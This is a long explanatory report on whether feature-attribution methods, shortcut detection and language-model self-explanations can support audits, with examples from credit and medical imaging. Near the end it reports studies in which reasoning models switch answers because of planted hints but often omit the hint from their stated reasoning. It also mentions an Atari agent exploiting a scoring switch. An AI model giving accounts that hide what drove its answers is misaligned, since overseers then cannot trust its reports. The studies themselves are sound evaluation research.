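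The basic methods did worse in the retraining tests by Hooker and colleagues, who removed pixels from photo collections and retrained the networks on what was left. Accuracy fell no more when they removed the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation than when they removed random pixels. Only VarGrad and a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image clearly beat random removal. Song and colleagues later found that blurring a map usually improves its result in this test, so part of these two methods' advantage may come from the shape of their maps.

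In medicine, the best-known comparison is *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* by Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022). They compared seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions, and had other radiologists mark the same scans as a benchmark. Grad-CAM generally located the conditions best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on conditions that were small or had complicated shapes.

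This is strong evidence against using such maps to show a doctor where a small lesion is. It is weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful to the model, because a correct map of the classifier that relied on metal tokens would also miss the lesion.

### Tables of data

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one input at a time with its average and records how much the output changes. The models were logistic regression and two kinds of decision-tree ensemble, with no neural networks.

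One of their measures, faithfulness estimate, runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The team grouped the models by accuracy and looked at cases that all the models got right. Across these groups, feature ablation averaged between 0.81 and 0.94, Kernel SHAP between 0.28 and 0.57, and LIME between −0.08 and 0.28. But the measure, like feature ablation, replaces features and records the change, which gives feature ablation an unfair advantage. When the team instead removed features one after another in order of importance, the three methods scored almost the same. LIME's explanations were more stable than Kernel SHAP's in every group.

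Sarpong and Commey describe a similar problem with measures that check whether the scores add up to the change in output. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values pass this check by design, so passing is not evidence that they are useful. An examiner has to make sure the check does not simply repeat the method's own calculation.

Some of the low scores may reflect too few samples. Pereira and colleagues gave LIME and Kernel SHAP 200 sample inputs per explanation, although one dataset had 1,776 features. They also found only a weak link between a model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations, so an accurate model's explanations need checking as much as a poor model's.

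The best method can be different for neural networks on tabular data. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a network on 20,000 security alerts from a university in Estonia. They compared LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which explains an output by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. DeepLIFT did best on faithfulness, stability and simplicity. It also agreed most with the university's security analysts on the five features they considered important, but that tests plausibility. The study covered only one network, so it doesn't establish DeepLIFT as a safe default.

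### Disagreement between methods

If methods differ this much on benchmarks, an auditor who runs several of them will often get different answers for the same case. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on four datasets of tables, text and images. They measured how often two methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign, and found that the methods often disagreed. Many of the data scientists they questioned relied on ad hoc rules of thumb to deal with such conflicts.

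Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, as in the credit model. A rule requiring several methods to agree would therefore reject some correct explanations.

The same method can also give different explanations when the data are represented differently. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept the classifier fixed and replaced exact ages with age ranges. The predicted class changed in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, depending on the ranges. But in 45% to 94% of cases, the SHAP scores changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. SHAP's score for age changed by more than its normal variation between runs in all six versions of the experiment, while LIME's did so in only two. LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's from run to run, which makes real changes harder to detect.

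The order of the features barely changed, and the top three stayed the same. An audit for age discrimination would therefore be safer if it checked whether age ranks near the top rather than setting a maximum score for age, because a developer might meet that maximum by choosing different age ranges.

### Planted faults

Most measures only compare a method with other methods, as *XAI-Units* (2025) points out, whereas a planted fault can show whether the method is right. For *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues inserted artificial words that gave away the label into text-classification data and checked whether attribution methods ranked those words first. Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on the simplest shortcuts. They recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model.

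*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted faults in classifiers that use both an image and a text. Its method estimates how much of a prediction comes from the image, how much from the text and how much from the two together. One experiment added a hospital token to chest X-rays, much like the metal token in the pneumonia example. The text accounted for 71.7% of the prediction without the token, and the image accounted for 77.7% with it.

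Across the experiments, the method flagged every case with an image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a text shortcut, with no false alarms. The samples were tiny, with at most 15 inputs per group for handwritten digits and 10 for X-rays. The method detects departures from a model's usual behaviour, so it might miss reliance on the token if nearly every scan from a hospital carried it.

A planted fault can test whether a method finds a mark, and also whether its scores reflect how much the network relies on that mark. *Hide and Seek* (2026) puts a coloured block in 0% to 100% of the training images and trains a separate classifier at each rate. As the rate rises, the classifier relies more on the block and less on the real content, so a good method's scores for the real content should fall accordingly. This second test is harder and closer to an audit, where a network may use a shortcut only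 some of the time.

### Reasons for credit denials

The most relevant test for a bank is in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study with the US non-profit research group FinRegLab. The study used real American credit records from 2009 to 2017 and several lending models, from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features. A model rejected an applicant if it estimated the probability of default at above 10%.

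Five companies that sell explanation tools each named four reasons for every one of 3,000 rejected applicants. The researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. They did not know the right reasons, so they used two tests:

- **Similar applicants.** They looked for other applicants with almost the same values on the four named features. If the model approved those people, something other than the four reasons must have caused the refusal.
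- **Improved values.** They improved the four features and measured how far the predicted probability of default fell. They then did the same with random features and with features closely correlated with the named ones.

The tools that did well on both tests, for both simple and complex models, all used SHAP and identified the features with the largest positive scores, which raised the predicted risk most. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP scores by size regardless of sign, did well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), changing the features that weak tools identified sometimes moved the prediction in an unexpected direction.

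Ignoring the sign can produce the wrong reason for a refusal. Suppose late payments raise an applicant's risk score by 1 and a long credit history lowers it by 3. A tool that uses only the size of each effect would give the long credit history as the main reason for the refusal, although it was the strongest point in the applicant's favour. Two banks could both report that they use SHAP, but if one ignored the sign, only the other would send out sensible reasons.

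The good tools also mostly agreed with each other. For complex models they often identified different features, but most of these differences disappeared when the researchers grouped related features, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. A notice that cites "late payments" is therefore better supported than one that cites payments 60 days late.

The reasons were less useful as advice. The researchers asked companies to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For complex models, changing a few features was often not enough unless the changes were impractically large. Each of several hundred features has only a small effect, so an accurate list of four can still omit most of what the applicant would have to change.

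Blattner and Spiess caution that, although the better tools beat random and correlated features, the tests cannot confirm that the four reasons were the most important ones. Their models also had not gone through the repeated testing and revision that a bank would carry out before use. Still, a supervisor could copy both tests without knowing the right answer in advance, and the tests would have exposed the tools that failed.

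### Explanations as evidence of fairness

The same study looked at differences in approval between racial and ethnic groups. Some tools correctly identified features that contributed to the gap, but this did not show lenders how to remove it. When the companies recommended dropping a few of those features, fairness barely improved and the models became noticeably less accurate. Automated searches that built many alternative models and balanced fairness against accuracy did much better.

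An experiment on legal text gives a further reason for caution. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, to predict which articles of the human rights convention an applicant said a state had violated. They then trained versions with a penalty meant to reduce stereotypes.

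The penalty did not change the model's accuracy or the differences in its predictions by gender and ethnicity. But its SHAP explanations became less sufficient in all five training runs, meaning that the highlighted words alone supported the prediction less well. A penalty built from randomly shuffled word pairs had the same effect. An auditor who took the change in the explanations as evidence of a change in fairness would have been wrong. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that auditors have to measure fairness directly.

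### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Two equally accurate models can use different inputs, because many inputs carry the same information. One credit model might rely on late payments and another on the share of their credit limit that applicants use. Different explanations of the two models would then be correct. But the explanation method might also have created the difference, so an auditor needs to know whether it came from the models or the method.

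Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested this with 85 models for each of two tasks, predicting Californian house prices and the quality of red wine. They kept every model whose error was within 15% of the best model's, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. All the remaining models were combinations of decision trees, although the candidates included neural networks.

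SHAP gave two models different top features in 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wine. If such a difference is real, each model should react more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. This condition failed in 76% of the disagreements for houses and 66% of those for wine, so most of the differences did not match a difference in how the models behaved.

LIME's top features differed in only 3% of comparisons for houses and fewer than 1% for wine. These rates look better, but Spieker and colleagues warn that LIME may be hiding real differences between models. They leave open which explanation is right.

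In their other checks on houses, changing the top-ranked feature moved the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one in 94% of cases under both methods. For wine, the figures were 74% for SHAP and 80% for LIME. The size of the scores was much less reliable. The ratio between the top two scores failed to match the ratio of the two features' effects in 33% to 70% of cases, depending on task and method. Between 26% and 33% of supposedly irrelevant features also affected the prediction or explanation by more than the team's tolerance.

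A bank that retrains its model every few months could run into this problem repeatedly. To see how much the reasons depend on chance, it could train 100 copies of the model from different random starting points and compare their SHAP rankings, as *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) does with a credit model. If the main reason for refusals changes from one version to the next, the bank can also change each input and see whether the two models really respond differently.

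### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some failures are unavoidable, although the failures described so far could be due to poor settings or weak tests. Their main result covers methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores are complete and linear. Scores are complete if they add up to the difference between the output and a reference value, and linear if adding two models together adds their scores.

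A simple case with one input shows the problem. An applicant has late payments of c = 1.5, and the reference applicant has c = 0. Consider three models:

- In model A, the risk score is equal to c.
- In model B, the risk score rises steadily to 1.5 at c = 1 and then stays there.
- In model C, it rises to 2 at c = 1 and then falls steadily to 1.5 at c = 1.5.

All three models give the reference applicant a score of 0 and the real applicant a score of 1.5. Late payments are the only input, so completeness requires every such method to attribute 1.5 to them in all three models. But if the applicant slightly reduces their late payments, the risk falls in model A, stays the same in model B and rises in model C. Because the attribution is the same in each case, no rule for reading it can distinguish the models.

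Bilodeau and colleagues extend the argument to models with many inputs. They assume that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet. They also assume that the user sees only the attribution and uses it to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near the case, such as whether lowering an input would lower the risk. They prove that, in the worst case, the user can do no better than guessing. The user would answer "yes" at least as often when the correct answer is no as when it is yes.

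The results also apply to finding shortcuts and to advising people how to get a different decision. The most worrying consequence for an auditor is that an input with a score of zero may still matter. In the earlier credit example, debt scored zero because the applicant was compared with someone who had the same debt, but paying off the debt would have reversed the refusal.

The theorems describe the worst case over a class of models, and the models that banks use may avoid it. For example, if a bank's model never lowers the risk score when late payments increase, it cannot be model C, and the advice to reduce late payments is at worst useless. The theorems are therefore compatible with FinRegLab's finding that the best SHAP tools named features that mattered, but nobody can assume the same success on a new model without testing it.

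The main theorem does not cover methods that lack completeness, such as plain gradients, though these describe only very small changes. SHAP still divides the difference from a stated reference as its formula specifies. The theorems concern only conclusions that go beyond that division.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to answer, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out whether a lower debt would reverse a refusal, an examiner can lower the debt and run the model again. This takes many runs when the question involves many inputs or large regions of the input space, and the examiner still has to know what to ask. Attribution scores can suggest which inputs to try first.

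### Claims that an audit can rest on

| Family of methods | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients and averaged versions such as VarGrad | For plain gradients, how a very small change to an input would affect the output | How much an input contributed overall | True by definition for small changes; plain gradients did no better than random in retraining tests, though VarGrad did |
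| Grad-CAM and similar heat maps | The network uses this region, if the method has found planted marks on the same network | The same claim for another type of network, or the exact location of a small lesion | Grad-CAM's hit rate fell from 98% to 55% between networks in the tests by Nishankar and colleagues; radiologists located conditions better |
| LRP and DeepLIFT | How the output divides among the inputs under stated rules and, for DeepLIFT, a stated reference | That the method will work on a different network | DeepLIFT did best on the one network that Kalakoti and colleagues tested; LRP for transformers had suitable rules for one of seven |
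| Integrated gradients and SHAP | How the difference from a stated reference divides among the inputs; for tested SHAP tools, which inputs mattered to a refusal | What a change to an input would do, or that an input with a score of zero is unused | The best credit tools of Blattner and Spiess used SHAP; the impossibility theorems |
| LIME | Roughly how the model behaves in a stated neighbourhood, if the simple model fits well there | The main reasons for a refusal by a complex model, without further tests | LIME tools struggled on complex credit models; LIME varied more between runs than SHAP in the tests by Patel |
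| Feature ablation and other single removals | What happened to the output when a stated value replaced this input | That an input is irrelevant because removing it alone changed nothing | True by definition for the change made; a second input can hide the effect of the first |
| Counterfactual explanations | This change to the input would reverse the decision | That the change is feasible, or that no other input matters | Anyone with access can rerun the model; companies often found no realistic path to approval for complex credit models |

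## Do explanations reveal faults that accuracy tests miss?

Explanation methods have sometimes exposed shortcuts in models with excellent test scores, including some that a test on data from another source would probably have missed. In these cases, experts studied the explanations and then confirmed the fault by changing the input. In controlled experiments, however, people who did not already suspect a shortcut failed to reject the faulty model, and clinicians kept following a biased model even when its explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

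### Horses, aeroplanes and pinball

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known success. The team compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photos. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both did very well on the test photos, including those of horses. The team also computed heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photos had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed this pattern, because people rarely look through a whole dataset.

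To confirm the fault, Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse photos, which clearly weakened the older classifier's decision but barely changed the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from car to horse. They expected this classifier to fail on horses in the real world, so a test on untagged photos from another source would probably have revealed a problem, though not its cause.

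Researchers often call a model's use of a shortcut a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse called Hans that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

The neural network had a different fault. It accepted only square images, so the software padded the borders of each photo. In aeroplane photos the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as a cue. The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing the fault. They found it only when a program grouped the maps by similarity, a technique they call spectral relevance analysis, and the aeroplane maps fell into distinct groups. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. An outside test could easily have missed this fault,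 because most photos of flying aeroplanes show sky, and the same software would have padded them the same way.

In a third case, a network scored better than humans at an Atari pinball game, but its heat maps did not highlight the flippers. The researchers watched the games and saw the network nudge the virtual table so that the ball crossed a scoring switch indefinitely. Anyone watching would have seen this without a heat map, but nobody had a reason to watch when the score was so high.

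### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In COVID-19 models, an ordinary test revealed a fault before explanations did. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks as several recent publications had. They used 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from an online collection and more than 112,000 negative X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore separated positive from negative cases. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain, and networks trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the first dataset. Using simpler models did not close the gap, nor did counting only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

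Explanations helped find the cause. Saliency maps often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The team also trained generative adversarial networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often also changed the markers and borders.

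The researchers then swapped the markers between positive and negative X-rays. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and a marker typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

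Position is the more worrying cue for a regulator because it differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets, so it could also improve the networks' scores on the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that outside tests are not enough and that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their results support a somewhat weaker claim. The outside test alone would have justified rejecting these networks, but developers could not have learned from it what to fix. A network whose shortcuts all worked in Spain might also have passed.

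Another approach looks for shortcuts in the data without explaining the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each check for one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. It only tests for shortcuts that someone already suspects, and it shows which ones a model could learn but not whether a particular model uses them.

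### Faults that spread from a shared model

Many developers now build on a foundation model, a large network that somebody else has trained on broad data, and a shortcut in that network can affect every product built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied models trained without labels for a specific task. They built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model, and it reached an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It correctly classified every X-ray that came from an American hospital. On X-rays from a more varied online collection, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative cases.

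Kauffmann and colleagues examined PubMedCLIP with BiLRP, a version of LRP that shows which features of two images make a model treat them as similar. In pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the similarity came from text printed on both images. BiLRP revealed this without information about where each X-ray came from. But they point out that breaking accuracy down by source also exposes the weakness, as long as the tester knows the sources. Requiring developers to report results by source would have caught this fault without an explanation method.

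They found similar problems in general-purpose image models. CLIP matched photos of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When they added the logo to every truck photo, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people in fish photos rather than the fish. On a rebalanced set in which every photo contained a person, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. In a test on new photos, drops this small could be mistaken for normal variation.

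The last example is a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares each photo with photos of sound products. Explanations showed that it relied partly on very fine image detail unrelated to the defects. The researchers then switched to a better resizing program that smooths out such detail, and the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Testing on photos from another factory would not have revealed this fault if the tester had resized them with the old program.

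Some faults are harder to classify. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and treated a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. The visit does carry information, so the model might also do well at another hospital with similar customs, but its predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed. An explanation can alert a clinician to such an input, but somebody still has to decide whether the model should use it.

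### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Published case studies are a biased sample because researchers rarely write about the faults their heat maps failed to show. An experiment with planted faults avoids this problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three shortcuts (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs. A model counted as faulty only if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class linked to it, and as sound only if this happened to fewer than 10%.

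The team tested four gradient-based methods, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, as well as concept activation vectors (TCAV) and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. When the tester knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the heat maps for hand X-rays were fairly close to the correct map, with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21. TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the tester included them among the concepts, but its scores for other concepts showed no sign of a problem.

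The heat maps also produced false alarms, tending to highlight the tag even for sound models that ignored it. On the hand X-rays, the maps of sound models had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the map that would have been correct for a faulty model. A highlighted tag therefore doesn't prove that the model uses it, so examiners need to remove or swap the tag and run the model again, as Lapuschkin and DeGrave did.

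Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
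|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, explanations lowered the model's median rating from 4 to 3, which is only the middle of the scale. The median does not show how many people found the shortcut.

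### Software as the first reader

Explanations may contain evidence of a fault even if people cannot see it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply to Adebayo and colleagues. For each of three planted shortcuts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on images of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a faulty model. On models not used in its training, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for random guessing.

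The classifier could also identify faulty models from heat maps of images without the shortcut. When such an image belonged to the class linked to the shortcut, the classifier was right 84% to 90% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain signs of a fault, but that people cannot perceive these signs. However, they trained their classifier on models with the same planted fault. An examiner who could build 100 faulty models to train such a classifier would already know which fault to look for.

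Auditors can group explanations, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did for the aeroplanes, without already knowing of a fault. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extend this idea to sound in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. Their software cuts out the parts of a recording that best explain a classifier's decision, and several audio-language models describe those parts. Another language model then lists the concepts that recur, and a person checks the list. In datasets where the researchers controlled which sounds occurred together, the method reliably found shortcuts, such as a classifier that used laughter to recognise applause. The auditor does not need to suspect laughter beforehand, but must recognise that it is the wrong reason when it appears on the list.

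Candidate shortcuts still need testing. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) first searches for possible shortcuts, then uses altered versions of the texts, written by language models, to check whether those shortcuts cause the predictions. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) starts from known sensitive attributes and studies where in an image a model detects them, so it is better suited to investigating a suspected fault than to finding a new one.

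### Clinicians and a biased model

Regulatory guidance has suggested that explanations could help users catch a model's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Everyone saw predictions from a standard model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for three others. A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw image explanations.

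Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). Explanations might therefore have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have offset the 11.3-point loss.

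The researchers had made the fault easy to see. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations showed the model focusing entirely on areas unrelated to the patient's condition. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that they highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, for example. The team expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions.

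This is strong evidence against relying on heat maps to help clinicians catch a model's errors during patient care. It is weaker evidence against using them to test a model before launch, because the clinicians were diagnosing patients rather than auditing software, and each saw only three biased predictions. An examiner could look for a pattern across hundreds of maps. Jabbour also recommended that researchers look for biased behaviour before deployment. The study was an online survey, and its participants were younger on average than clinicians as a whole.

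Heat maps may add little even when the model is sound. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

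### Looking for discrimination

People do better when asked to look for a particular fault. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 people, most of them not experts, a loan model that favoured men. Each person saw explanations for seven cases, one of which compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different decisions. The displays came from tools such as SHAP and LIME, but all used the same underlying scores, so the study compares ways of presenting an explanation, not explanation methods.

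Displays that explicitly stated each input's effect helped people understand the model. People who understood it better saw more bias in it and trusted it less. However, for every case, the questionnaire asked whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, and sex was one of only five inputs. The study therefore shows that a clear display can help people confirm a suspicion of bias, but not that they would look for bias unprompted. Kaufman and colleagues also found that changing the display's design could make the same model seem less biased and so raise people's trust in it, which a supplier could exploit.

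The best way to display an explanation can depend on the task. In a small study of hate-speech classifiers, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) asked people to rate how biased individual predictions were. Their ratings matched the measured unfairness better when the explanation showed only how strongly each word affected the prediction, not in which direction. In the credit study by Blattner and Spiess, ignoring the direction led to wrong reasons for a refusal. But an auditor looking for bias mainly needs to know whether a word such as "gay" or "Muslim" had a large effect.

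An explanation can also show a model's bias directly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people making parole decisions saw charts of how much each feature contributed to a model's overall bias, and their decisions became fairer. The researchers had no access to COMPAS, the commercial risk-scoring model they were imitating, so they generated the explanations from random numbers. The result suggests people can use good information about bias, but it does not show whether any method can supply that information for a real model.

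True but irrelevant information can have the opposite effect. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, less than the 94.8% it would have reached by predicting that everybody would pass. They showed 83 people eight of the model's decisions. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile and the decision, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and examples of similar candidates.

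The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% in the other two groups. It also trusted the model more than the group with the least information did. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender, and a smaller share did in each of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out how the model decided. Every detail on the screen was accurate, but Correll and colleagues had deliberately left out the feature-importance scores that would have exposed the model. Suppliers can do the same if they can choose what an examiner sees.

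### How rarely researchers test with people

Studies like these are rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested testing with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run such tests.

The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss a paper that mentions its user study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which tested with users. They argue that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would include a user test.

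Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used students in place of the doctors, pilots or security analysts who would use the system. Often the researchers just asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one, both of which measure only plausibility.

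## Can a language model explain itself?

A language model's account of its own answer usually contains some real information about how the model decides, but it can omit the reason that mattered most. When a planted hint changed a model's answer in the main tests, the model mentioned the hint in a quarter to nine tenths of cases, depending on the model, the hint and the judge. An auditor can follow up a bad reason that appears in the account, but learns much less when none appears.

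### Word scores and long answers

The attribution methods described so far explain a single number, such as the probability of pneumonia. A language model drafting a bank's refusal letter, a use that the US guidance on model risk excludes, produces hundreds of such numbers. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes the probabilities for each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far. If every word were one token, a 400-word letter based on a 600-word application would need 400 explanations, with a total of 240,000 scores for the words of the application and about 80,000 for earlier words of the letter.

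Adding up these scores doesn't give the reason for the refusal. In the sentence "your income is too low", the word "low" depends heavily on "income is too", so a correct attribution would mostly reflect grammar. Finding the reason gets harder when the model reasons in writing before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "so the bank should refuse", the refusal in the letter depends on that line, and a faithful score would highlight it instead of the applicant's debts.

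An alternative is to read the model's own explanation, either in its chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) or in its reply when a user asks for an explanation afterwards. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such explanations are accessible, can express complicated rules and allow follow-up questions. However, the model generates them in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process forces them to match the computation behind the answer. For example, the text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained described X-rays it had never received.

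### Planting a hint

The standard test plants a reason, much as other tests plant a fault. Testers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful account should mention it. The result is

share mentioned = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

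Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of their cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Accounts that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed account may still be incomplete. The team also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to make a model rely on such hints more often, but its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

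These were still improvements on older models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that models trained to reason before answering mention such cues significantly more often than models without that training.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The hints changed an answer in 10,276 cases. Young then used two methods to check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 classified whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second was a search for keywords such as "professor", with only the remaining cases sent to a panel of three models.

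| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

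The sixth hint, which always put the wrong answer first, changed too few answers for a useful comparison. According to Sonnet's verdicts, models were most open about hints that involved breaking rules and least open about those that applied social pressure. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did not predict the rate.

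A disclosure rate depends on the test, including the judge, as much as on the model. For the professor's hint, the keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Sonnet also required the reasoning to rely on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that Sonnet applied a broader definition of acknowledgement.

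Readers who see only the final answer miss most of these admissions. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. An examiner who wants to use such admissions needs access to the reasoning.

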